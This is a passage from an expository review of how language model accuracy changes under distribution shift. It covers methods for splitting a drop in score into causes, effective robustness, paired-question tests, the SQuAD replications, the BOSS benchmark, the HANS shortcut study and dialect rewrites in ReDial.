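The mix therefore accounts for 0.132 in total and the accuracy within topics for 0.068. These figures lie between those of the two orders. No single split is the true one, because the figures depend on how the split is calculated.

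Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for real inputs, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which dataset an input came from. When the two datasets are the same size, they weight each old input by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new input by the probability that it is old. An input that could only have come from one of the datasets gets almost no weight.

They tried this on census data, with a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict employment. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out people's education, which differs between the states and affects employment. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and the answer, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and DISDE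 attributed most of the loss to the mix of ages. Giving more weight to older people in the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

The split can therefore help identify a remedy. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the method to language models that stand in for consumers in market research. If the simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, a company can reweight the answers. But reweighting won't help if the model also exaggerates how much those shoppers want to buy, because the answers themselves are wrong.

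Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on tables and satellite images, but free text is harder. A classifier could probably recognise nearly every ReDial question written in African American English, so the two dialects would have almost no inputs in common. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a conditional shift is ill-defined when the two datasets cover different inputs, and proposes one that remains well defined.

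DISDE can also work with a coarser description of the input, such as its topic. For a paired rewrite, that description could be the underlying problem. The original and rewritten tests then have exactly the same mix of problems, so DISDE assigns the whole fall to step 2, even though the correct answers have not changed. A large loss in step 2 means only that the model does worse on inputs with the same description. This can happen because the wording changed, the questions became harder or the correct answers changed.

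A small average fall in score can also hide a large fall for some users. Singh and colleagues imagine an algorithm that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. That difference may not matter clinically, but accuracy could fall much further for one group of patients. Their method tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount for any group above a chosen size, and only then looks for the cause.

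### Allowing for information the model cannot see

These methods assume that the researchers know how the model did on the new data. Often they have only unlabelled text, and must estimate the new score by reweighting old examples. In their work on omitted variables, Lin and colleagues put a limit on how wrong such an estimate can be when relevant facts are missing from the model's representation of the text:

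|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data give two of these quantities. σ is the typical error when someone tries to predict the model's loss from the representation, and ν grows as the old and new texts look less alike. The other three describe the missing information and cannot be read off the data:

- C_Y is how much the missing information would improve the prediction of the loss
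- C_D is how much it would change the weights on the old examples
- ρ is how closely the two corrections go together

Suppose the estimated error rate is 20%, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.25. If ρ · C_Y · C_D is 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.1, so the true error rate could be as high as 30%. If ρ · C_Y · C_D is 0.4, the bound is 0.2 and the true error rate could be as high as 40%. The researcher has to justify the value chosen for ρ · C_Y · C_D, for instance by leaving out a known feature and seeing how much difference it makes.

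The bound also rests on two assumptions. First, inputs with the same text and the same missing facts must have the same average loss in the old and new data. Second, every combination of text and missing facts in the new data must have some chance of appearing in the old data, so the bound does not apply if the new texts are of a kind that the old data could never contain.

Lin and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on MATH, a set of problems from school maths competitions, and on two altered versions of those problems from MATH-Perturb. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the solution. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and the gap was larger when the logic had changed. Because the team had the answers, they could also calculate how strong the missing information must have been to close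 the gap, and it was much stronger for the problems with new logic. They expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training, so some of what they call omitted variables may be the model's familiarity with particular problems.

### Effective robustness

Another approach compares a model with other models. Better models usually score higher on both the reference data and the shifted data, so a high shifted score may show only that the model is good in general. Effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the shifted data above what its reference accuracy would predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines it in terms of a baseline β:

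effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(reference accuracy)

To find β, researchers test a group of ordinary models on both datasets, convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), and fit a line. They use logits because the points then tend to fall closer to a straight line. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the procedure for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Researchers then use the line to predict the new model's logit, convert that logit back to an accuracy, and subtract the result from the model's real accuracy.

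In an invented example, the line has a slope of 1 and lowers every logit by 0.81. A model with 80% on the reference data should get 64% on the shifted data, one with 90% should get 80%, and one with 95% should get about 89%, which are raw drops of 16, 10 and 6 points. All three models lie on the line, so each has an effective robustness of zero, although the 95% model looks the most robust if judged by the raw drop. A fourth model with 90% on the reference data and 85% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 5 points.

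The 95% model still has the highest shifted accuracy of the four. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore also uses relative robustness, which is the change an intervention makes to the shifted accuracy itself. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) points out that a new model can improve on the shifted data by moving further up the same line, which gives it relative robustness but no effective robustness.

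The measure depends on the line fitted to the ordinary models' scores, and those scores may not lie on a line. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) therefore checks the fit in every experiment that uses the measure. The reference data can also favour some models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for image models trained on ImageNet and those trained on YFCC, a collection of photos with captions. Only the first group has trained on ImageNet, so a YFCC model may score low on it, which makes the model's score on shifted photos look high by comparison.

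This is a problem for language models whose training data is private. The amount of data seems to matter less than its kind. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites an experiment in which image models trained on random subsets of a dataset were less accurate but had the same effective robustness. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for today's language models.

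### Counting the answers that changed

Paired rewrites allow a more direct comparison, because each question is compared with its own rewrite. Suppose 1,000 questions come in two wordings. The model gets 710 right in both, 90 right only in the original, 40 right only in the rewrite and 160 wrong in both. Its score falls from 80% to 75%, a net loss of 50 correct answers, but 130 answers changed between right and wrong.

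McNemar's test, which the ReDial team used, asks whether the 130 could have split 90 to 40 by chance if the wording made a loss no more likely than a gain. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 40)² / (90 + 40) = 2,500 / 130 ≈ 19.2

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce 19.2 or more less than once in 80,000 tests. A common correction for small samples lowers the statistic to 18.5. The statistic leaves out the 870 questions with the same result in both versions, but they matter for the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in score is about 2.8 to 7.2 points.

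Keeping the pairs together makes the test more sensitive. If a researcher treated the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated questions, the comparable statistic would be about 7.2. If 50 answers had changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the fall would still be 5 points, but McNemar's statistic would be 50 because all the changes went one way.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three figures to show how much correct answers depend on the wording. In this example, the model answers 71% of questions correctly in every wording and 84% in at least one, and its average accuracy across the wordings is 77.5%. The 71% is the relevant figure for a teacher who needs dependable answers.

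Researchers can ask every original question twice to see how many answers change at random. If 60 answers change between two runs of the same wording, some of the 130 changes after a rewrite may also be random, though random variation should produce about as many gains as losses.

### Comparing with people, paraphrases and new questions

McNemar's test can show that a rewrite lowered the score, but not which property of the rewrite caused the drop. Human scores help rule out harder questions and bad answer keys as causes, as they did for the new SQuAD test sets. If a model loses 8 points and people lose 3, about 5 points need another explanation. This subtraction is rough, since a point lost near the top of the scale may not mean the same as a point lost in the middle.

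Rewriting a question in a dialect also changes its wording, and any new wording might lower a model's score. The natural control is a neutral paraphrase, which rewords the question in the same variety and register as the original. If the score falls by 9 points on the dialect version and 4 on the paraphrase, only about 5 points of the fall can come from the dialect.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, show why this control is needed. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models from 2024 or earlier on the original and paraphrased questions. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings of a question for about 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

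The team also drew 1,000 random versions of each test, in which every question appeared in one of its six wordings. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the mixed versions. Five scored within the middle half of the range for those versions, and one scored lower on the original. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Scores on the original wording are therefore a fair guide to which model is better, but they tend to overstate how good each one is. The count of 28 does not measure the size of that overstatement, because scores on thousands of questions vary so little between random versions that even a slight fall would put a model in that group.

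More accurate models tended to be more consistent among the larger models (a correlation of 0.79) but less consistent among the smaller ones (−0.51). One likely reason is that six of the small models scored about 25% on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option number, whatever the wording. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote usually raised accuracy by less than 3% and made answers about 7% less consistent. The 34 models predate most current reasoning models, which may behave differently.

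The study's weak point is its paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases kept the meaning of the questions because models averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth. That shows the paraphrases were about equally hard, but all five could still have been slightly less clear than the original. The prompt also told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is a problem for questions that ask which statement is not true. The team plans to check the paraphrases manually. A dialect study could use a better control by asking the speakers who rewrite each question in dialect to paraphrase it in Standardized English too. Both versions would then have the same authors and the same opportunities for error.

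The model may also have memorised the original questions, as may have happened with GSM8K. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks of different ages, since older ones have had more time to get into training data. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of more models on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not significant.

A stronger check uses new questions that no model can have seen. Suppose a model scores 85% on published questions and 75% on rewrites of them. It then scores 79% on new questions of the same kind and 75% on rewrites of those. The score falls by 10 points for the published questions and 4 for the new ones, so the model probably loses about 6 of the 10 points because the rewrites are less familiar than the published questions. This comparison requires the new questions to be as hard as the published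 ones, which the equal scores on the rewrites suggest.

Paraphrasing alone cannot show how much of a fall in score the shift explains, because a model may recognise a reworded famous problem and recall the answer. Calderon and colleagues mention that pretraining data may also have included test data from various domains, which would raise scores on the "new" domains and could hide a drop.

### Which test sets are still informative?

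None of this helps if the shifted test set is too easy to reveal a difference. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed 177 research papers from 2020 to 2022 for *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) and collected 101 pairings of a training set with a shifted test set. They then fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and compared the scores.

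In 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on the standard test and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these pairings are no longer much use for studying robustness, especially as a small model often did this well. Almost all the pairings for checking claims against evidence and for recognising paraphrases remained difficult. No reading-comprehension model scored over 90% and kept that score on shifted text. Some pairings are hard to judge because scores were similar but low on both tests, and a gap might appear once models improve on the standard test.

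The falls on challenge sets varied just as much. Among models that scored at least 85% on their standard test, the best score on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion was 94.5%, 2.1 points below the same model's standard score. On PAWS-QQP, which pairs questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, the best score was 50.9%, a fall of 42.2 points.

A model that passes one shifted test may fail another on the same task. All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard test for spotting duplicate questions. On 53 simple checks, such as handling negation or the order of events, their scores went as low as 51%, and on seven of the checks no model got above 60%. These models are now old, and more of the test sets may be too easy for stronger ones.

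Interpreting scores on the test sets that remain hard also requires the target drop. The best reading-comprehension model scored 66.6 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, which was 24.9 points below its score on the standard test set. Comparing it with a model trained on NewsQA would show how many of those points it lost because the questions are harder or the answers unreliable, and how many because it was trained on other text.

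## What happens when the topic or the source of the text changes?

A model usually does worse on text from a source it was not trained on, but the drop ranges from a fraction of a point to more than 40 points. Comparing datasets from separate projects rarely shows what caused the drop, because the datasets differ in more than their sources. SQuAD uses Wikipedia passages and NewsQA uses news articles, but different people also wrote the questions, under different instructions. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* points out that human scores on the two tests differ by 10 F1 points, so the subject matter of news is unlikely to account for all of a model's drop on NewsQA.

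### The SQuAD procedure on four sources

That study avoided the problem by repeating SQuAD's procedure on each new source. Its crowdworkers got the same instructions and time limits as SQuAD's, and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. For each passage, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others also answered them. The passages were matched to SQuAD's in length, so that reviews or posts would not be easier just because they were shorter.

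Besides the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets, the team made a new Wikipedia set from articles that SQuAD had not used, as they stood in about June 2016. This set is a control, because any accidental change in the procedure should lower scores there too. It also shows whether years of competition on SQuAD's leaderboard had favoured models that happened to suit its test questions. The team ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard on the new sets, as their developers had submitted them. The table gives the falls in F1 points, and its last column comes from a straight line fitted to all the models' scores.

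| Source of passages | Average fall, models | Fall, people | Points gained per extra point on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The models' scores fell so little on the new Wikipedia questions that neither repeating the procedure nor the models' familiarity with the original test can explain much of the drop on Reddit and Amazon. People's scores fell only slightly more on Reddit and Amazon than on new Wikipedia passages, so the change of source seems to have barely affected them. These people were the researchers themselves, who each practised on 500 questions first, so casual readers might do worse.

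The relation between old and new scores was nearly linear. SQuAD scores accounted for 89% of the variation between models on Amazon and 97% on the New York Times. Work that raised SQuAD scores had therefore also raised scores on text developers had not targeted. On Amazon, the gap between old and new scores also narrowed as models improved. BiDAF, an older model, lost 21.0 points (from 77.2 to 56.2), while a large version of BERT lost 11.9 (from 92.7 to 80.8).

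But people were far above the line. They and XLNet, the best model at the time, both averaged 95.1 on SQuAD. On Amazon reviews, people scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7, a 10-point gap that the original benchmark did not show. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times set, while other models with similar SQuAD scores, including a variant of XLNet, lost much less. The researchers suspected unusual punctuation characters, but replacing them did not help.

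They then tested whether a different mix of questions explained the fall in scores. They sorted questions by the type of answer, by how differently the question and the answering sentence were built, and by the reasoning involved, and reweighted the SQuAD scores to match the mix in each new set. In samples of 192 questions per set, world knowledge was needed to connect the wording of the question with that of the passage in 8.3% of questions on SQuAD, 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon. Yet reweighting by type of reasoning explained almost none of the fall, and the other two explained only a little. The models were therefore less accurate within the categories the team tried, and the study does not explain why newspaper text was so much easier for them than Reddit posts.

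More varied training helped some models. The researchers also tested competition entries trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best of them, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others stayed close to the trend line for SQuAD-only models, and all scored below people. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are not estimates of how current chatbots would perform.

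### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Developers had trained the models on the SQuAD leaderboard for the task, but large language models can also answer from a prompt. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches by testing more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the reference dataset, and the other 15 included the four replications, trivia, film plots, medical articles and English exams from China.

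The team measured effective robustness against a line fitted to the fully fine-tuned models. Those models stayed near the line whatever their architecture, and their size made little difference. Methods that adjust only a small share of a model's parameters also made little difference, as did RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness.

Prompted models, with or without worked examples, were above the line, meaning that they did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two did about equally well on the other 15 datasets. Someone who needed answers about medical articles would have had no strong reason to prefer either, although the prompted model looked much more robust. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in the product-opinion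 task of Calderon and colleagues.

Fine-tuning seems to help a model mainly on the dataset it was trained on. Awadalla and colleagues trained some GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD questions, and effective robustness decreased as the number of questions grew. The models probably learned some of SQuAD's conventions, such as how much detail an answer should include, which are less useful on other datasets. A model that has seen no SQuAD examples in its prompt or in fine-tuning lacks this advantage on SQuAD, unless the developer included SQuAD in pretraining.

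The 15 sets had different question writers and formats, so the size of a drop in performance is harder to interpret than in the SQuAD replications. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models were tested on the same sets.

### BOSS, a collection of difficult shifts

If researchers may choose any two datasets, they can make a model look robust by choosing similar ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, thought that many earlier studies had done so unintentionally, by picking whatever datasets were popular. They built BOSS, a benchmark with one training set and three shifted test sets for each of five tasks, and chose the 20 datasets by three rules:

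1. The training set should be large and varied, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task.
2. The shifted sets should come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training set and from each other. To measure this, the team had a model called SimCSE turn each text into a vector, averaged the vectors for each dataset, and calculated how closely the averages pointed in the same direction.
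3. Among the remaining candidates from each source, the team preferred the set on which a model trained on the first dataset lost the most.

The table gives each task's scores for a model fine-tuned in the standard way. The scores are F1 for names and question answering, and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Training set and score | Shifted sets and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews, 90.9 | DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be difficult), 47.4; SemEval (tweets), 49.9; SST (sentences from film reviews), 75.2 |
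| Toxic language | Civil Comments (public comments online), 87.2 | AdvCivil (comments altered to fool a model), 57.5; Implicit Hate (tweets), 63.8; ToxiGen (GPT-3 text about minority groups), 68.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI (ten genres), 89.4 | ANLI (sentences written to fool models), 36.2; ContractNLI (contracts), 37.1; WANLI (GPT-3 text), 63.3 |
| Names | Few-NERD (Wikipedia), 79.9 | CoNLL (Reuters news), 69.1; E-NER (legal text), 48.0; WNUT (social media), 45.5 |
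| Answering questions | SQuAD (Wikipedia), 93.1 | AdversarialQA (questions written to fool models), 51.2; NewsQA (CNN articles), 63.8; SearchQA (quiz questions with search results), 37.5 |

The toxic-language row is less certain because another table in the 2023 preprint gives the fine-tuned model's scores as 88.6 on Civil Comments and 50.7 on AdvCivil. Six of the 15 shifted sets contain text that GPT-3 generated or that people or programs deliberately made difficult, so they test more than a natural change of topic or source.

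### A sentiment model that looked robust

A sentiment model's score can depend heavily on the test set. Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large, a Google language model, on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories and tested it on all seven candidate sentiment datasets.

| Test set | Kind of text | Average length | Similarity to Amazon set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
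| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Yelp | Reviews | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | Difficult sentences | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4 |

A researcher who tested the model only on IMDb would see its accuracy rise slightly and conclude that it could judge opinions about films as well as opinions about products. A researcher who tested it only on tweets would see its accuracy fall and conclude that it did not transfer well to new kinds of text.

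Text length fits these results much better than topic does. The model got about 90% or more on every set of long texts and 75% or less on every set of short ones, perhaps because reviewers repeat their verdict in a long review, while a single sentence may only hint at it. IMDb and SST both consist of opinions on films, but the model was 17.5 points more accurate on IMDb. DynaSent is closer in meaning to the Amazon reviews than IMDb or Yelp is, yet it had the lowest accuracy. The answer categories also differ. DSC and IMDb contain only positive and negative reviews, so the model never had to recognise a neutral one, but it still scored 89.3% on Yelp, which has all three categories.

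Some tweets may also be too ambiguous for anyone to classify reliably. The target drop is unknown because no model trained on tweets is available for comparison, but a prompted model gives some idea of the accuracy that was possible. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted without examples, was about 5 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model on Amazon reviews. But it scored 68.3% on tweets and 74.5% on DynaSent, 18 and 27 points higher than the fine-tuned model. If GPT-3.5-turbo had not seen the answers in training, at least that much of the fine-tuned model's drop in accuracy was avoidable.

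Because of the third rule, an average over BOSS cannot estimate how much a model usually loses on new text. The Amazon model lost an average of 33.5 points on the three chosen sentiment sets, but 15.9 on all six candidates outside Amazon. Even the second figure depends on which datasets happened to exist. BOSS is better suited to testing whether a new method helps with shifts known to be difficult. Yuan and colleagues tried five such methods, and none consistently improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

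They also tested prompted models on all five tasks. Fine-tuned models generally did better on the data they had trained on, and prompted models did better on most shifted sets. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, again without examples, scored 83.7 on SQuAD, 9 points below the fine-tuned model, and 63.7 on SearchQA, 26 points above it. The fine-tuned model still did better on some shifted sets, such as NewsQA, where it led by 9 points. Prompting with worked examples from the shifted dataset was often no better than using examples from the original training set, except in question answering, where they probably showed the model what form an answer should take. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and most have since been replaced.

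### Three relations between ordinary and shifted scores

The SQuAD replications compared finished models. Yuan and colleagues also wanted to see what happens to shifted scores as a model learns, so they varied its size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of parameters that training could change. They then plotted each version's score on the training domain against its score on the shifted data. The plots had three typical shapes:

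- **A rising line.** This was the most common shape, and it covered all the shifts in sentiment and names and most of those in toxic language. Shifted scores rose steadily with ordinary scores, but more slowly, so the gap grew.
- **A line with a bend.** In question answering, shifted scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. The proposed explanation is that a model first learns accidental patterns in SQuAD and only later the skill that also works on other questions.
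- **A V.** In judging whether one sentence follows from another, shifted scores mostly fell at first and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability become good at a simpler task, such as spotting shared words, before they learn the real one.

The gap grows for the first shape, whereas it narrowed in the SQuAD replications. The replications included only finished question-answering models, most of which may already have been past the bend, and this could explain the difference.

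The V-shaped pattern needs more caution. In the published example, which goes from MNLI to ANLI, the shifted scores all lie between about 28% and 38%. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so the models move from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. The shift to AdvCivil, whose comments a program had altered to fool a model, fitted none of the shapes, as scores fell steadily while models got better at ordinary comments.

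### Unseen genres and the word-overlap shortcut

In the task that produced the V, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the MNLI dataset for this task. Its training data comes from fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. Half of the test data comes from five other genres, including face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters and the official report on the attacks of September 11.

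Changing the genre made almost no difference. ESIM, a strong model at the time, scored 72.3% on the genres in its training data and 72.1% on new ones. Its lowest score, 67.9%, was on magazine articles, a genre it had trained on.

The result was quite different on SNLI, an earlier test of the same kind from another project, in which the first sentence of each pair is an image caption. ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI after training on MNLI and 86.7% after training on SNLI itself. The source drop was 11.6 points, and the target drop was 26.0 points.

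Williams and colleagues' method may explain why new genres were so easy. They took only the first sentence of each pair from the genre. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences, and in every genre they had to write one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model could therefore benefit from the crowdworkers' habits in all ten genres.

One such habit was to reuse the words of the first sentence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MNLI training data for pairs whose second sentence contained only words from the first. They found 2,158 pairs where the answer was entailment and 261 where it was something else. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would do well on MNLI without understanding who did what to whom.

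The team created HANS to find out whether models did this. It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. Half of the pairs follow the shortcut and half break it. The only two answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of two models trained on MNLI for pairs that break each version of the shortcut.

| Words in the second sentence | Example that is not entailment | ESIM | BERT |
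|---|---|---|---|
| Any words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" | 1% | 16% |
| Consecutive words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced" | 2% | 4% |
| A complete clause from the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept" | 1% | 16% |

In this study, ESIM scored 77% on MNLI and BERT scored 84%. When the shortcut gave the right answer, both models were correct at least 95% of the time. BERT averaged about 55% across the six parts of HANS, which could be mistaken for near-random guessing. Only the separate scores for each part show that it gave the same answer almost every time.

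HANS is also harder for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) and pairs where it gave the wrong one (77%), so they do not seem to have used the shortcut.

BERT could learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs of the types found in HANS to its training data, it got nearly everything on HANS right, and its MNLI score hardly changed. When they left some types out of the extra data, BERT still handled several of them, such as clauses introduced by "said that", with 98% accuracy, but it scored 0% on passive sentences. One likely reason is that the extra data included passives only with the opposite answer, so the model may have replaced the old shortcut with a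 new one.

### One model, many training runs

The BERT results above came from one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of the model. On MNLI, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

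The first HANS study reported 0% accuracy for BERT on these swaps. It might have reported 50% if the same training data had been in a different random order. A developer who chose the version with the best MNLI score would have had little idea how well it handled the swaps.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) suggests that the versions had learned different solutions. Researchers blended the parameters of two versions in different proportions. The blends tended to work well when both versions used the shortcut, but tended to do worse than either version when only one did.

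### Later results on HANS

Larger models of the same type did better. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found that RoBERTa-large reached 80% to 82% on HANS as a whole. BERT-base averaged 54% with one training program and 69% with another, though it scored about 84% on MNLI with both. Bhargava and colleagues attribute the gap in HANS scores to the implementation, since the architecture was the same. They also found that longer fine-tuning improved HANS scores, and they cite work that traces this to the few MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut, which take a model longer to learn. Greater size did not always help, since four smaller versions of BERT all stayed near 50%.

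The basic failure is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of pair that break the shortcut. The best correction that kept accuracy high on the other pairs raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. The 9.5% and 55.5% figures varied a lot between the three training runs. BERT is an old model, but this recent test shows that the problem persists for developers who still fine-tune small classifiers in the usual way.

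In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models from Meta and the French company Mistral by prompting them with questions from HANS, MNLI and three similar benchmarks. The largest was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, all six did rather poorly on HANS and MNLI. This may partly reflect confusion about the format, because they were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Scores clearly improved with one example and levelled off at around ten examples. The team found almost no overlap between HANS and the text used to train two of its own models, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain progress on HANS.

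Some of the answers that are still marked wrong on MNLI may be defensible. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 pairs that the largest Llama model was marked wrong on and found that every one was open to interpretation. Models of that size may therefore be close to the highest score achievable on MNLI, and small differences in their scores between genres would be hard to interpret.

None of these results covers a chatbot from 2025 or 2026. An overall HANS score for such a chatbot would not be enough, because it could again hide a large difference in accuracy between pairs that follow the shortcut and pairs that break it.

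### When the passage itself has changed

The "new" datasets may already be in a prompted model's pretraining data, so Yuan and colleagues counted only text from after the training date as a confirmed shift. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used eight models whose training data is public, so they could measure how far a passage had changed from the version in that data.

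Wikipedia made this possible because it keeps every past version of its articles. The team took passages from six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and collected versions that editors had since changed without removing the answer. This is a natural shift, in which the subject, the question and the answer stay the same while the text around them changes. The team then followed four steps:

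1. Ask the model each question without the passage, and discard the questions it gets right, since it may not need the passage for them.
2. Ask the remaining questions with the edited passage.
3. Compare the edited passage with the text of the same Wikipedia article in the model's training data, and record the highest similarity, on a scale up to 1.
4. Sort the passages into ten groups by similarity and calculate the model's accuracy in each.

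Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. The fitted lines had an average slope of about 66 across models and datasets, or roughly 6.6 points of accuracy for every 0.1 of similarity. The slopes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42. The slope was 84 for a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, but only 24 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Wu and colleagues suggest that the varied wording of edited passages may prompt models to reason more broadly, which would offset part of the loss on such tasks. The slope may also be lower because HotpotQA surrounds the relevant passages with irrelevant ones, which the team left unedited, so a smaller part of the input had changed.

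The most striking result came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from 2024, was 71.1% accurate on the most familiar passages and 12.5% accurate on the least familiar. Guessing at random would give about 50%, so lack of understanding alone cannot explain the 12.5%.

The very low scores on BoolQ may be a result of Step 1, which discards the questions a model answers correctly without the passage. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever it is unsure. Step 1 then leaves only questions whose answer is "no", so if the model ignores the passage, it scores 0% rather than 50%. A very low score may therefore mean that the model fell back on its first guess when the passage was unfamiliar. The group that scored lowest, at 12.5%, may also have been small, since one correct answer in eight would give that score.

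In the four datasets where the team tested people, their accuracy did not consistently decline on the less familiar passages, so the edits had probably not made the questions much harder to answer. At most 8.7% of the edited passages appeared word for word in the training data for any model and dataset. The models' performance still declined when the team used other measures of similarity or told the models to reason step by step.

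Still, the groups contained different questions, so this is a correlation. Articles that editors rewrite heavily may differ from stable ones in ways that affect models but not people. A stronger test would use both the old and the new version of the passage for each question and compare the model's answers. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues could not apply their method to leading commercial models because it requires the training data.

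## Do models answer as well when asked in another dialect?

Models usually answer slightly less well when asked in another dialect. When Lin and colleagues gave 13 models the ReDial questions in Standardized English and in African American English, every model scored lower in African American English, by 1 to 12 percentage points. In a 2026 repeat with newer models, scores fell by about 1.5 to 6 points. The rewritten questions also differ from the originals in other ways, so it is harder to say how much of the loss comes from the dialect.

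### The making of ReDial

The 1,216 questions come from seven existing benchmarks.

| Kind of question | Sources and number of questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | HumanEval 164, MBPP 150 | Write a Python function that passes a set of tests |
| Logic | LogicBench 200, FOLIO 162 | Decide what follows from some premises |
| Maths | GSM8K 150, SVAMP 150 | Solve a school word problem |
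| Planning | AsyncHow 240 | Find the shortest time in which someone can finish a set of steps |

One planning question is about a first fishing trip. The steps are to drive to the shop (10 minutes), compare rods (30), buy a rod (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). Steps can overlap unless one has to come before another. Buying the rod and the bait can therefore happen together, and the answer is 80 minutes. A model that adds up all the times gets 85 minutes.

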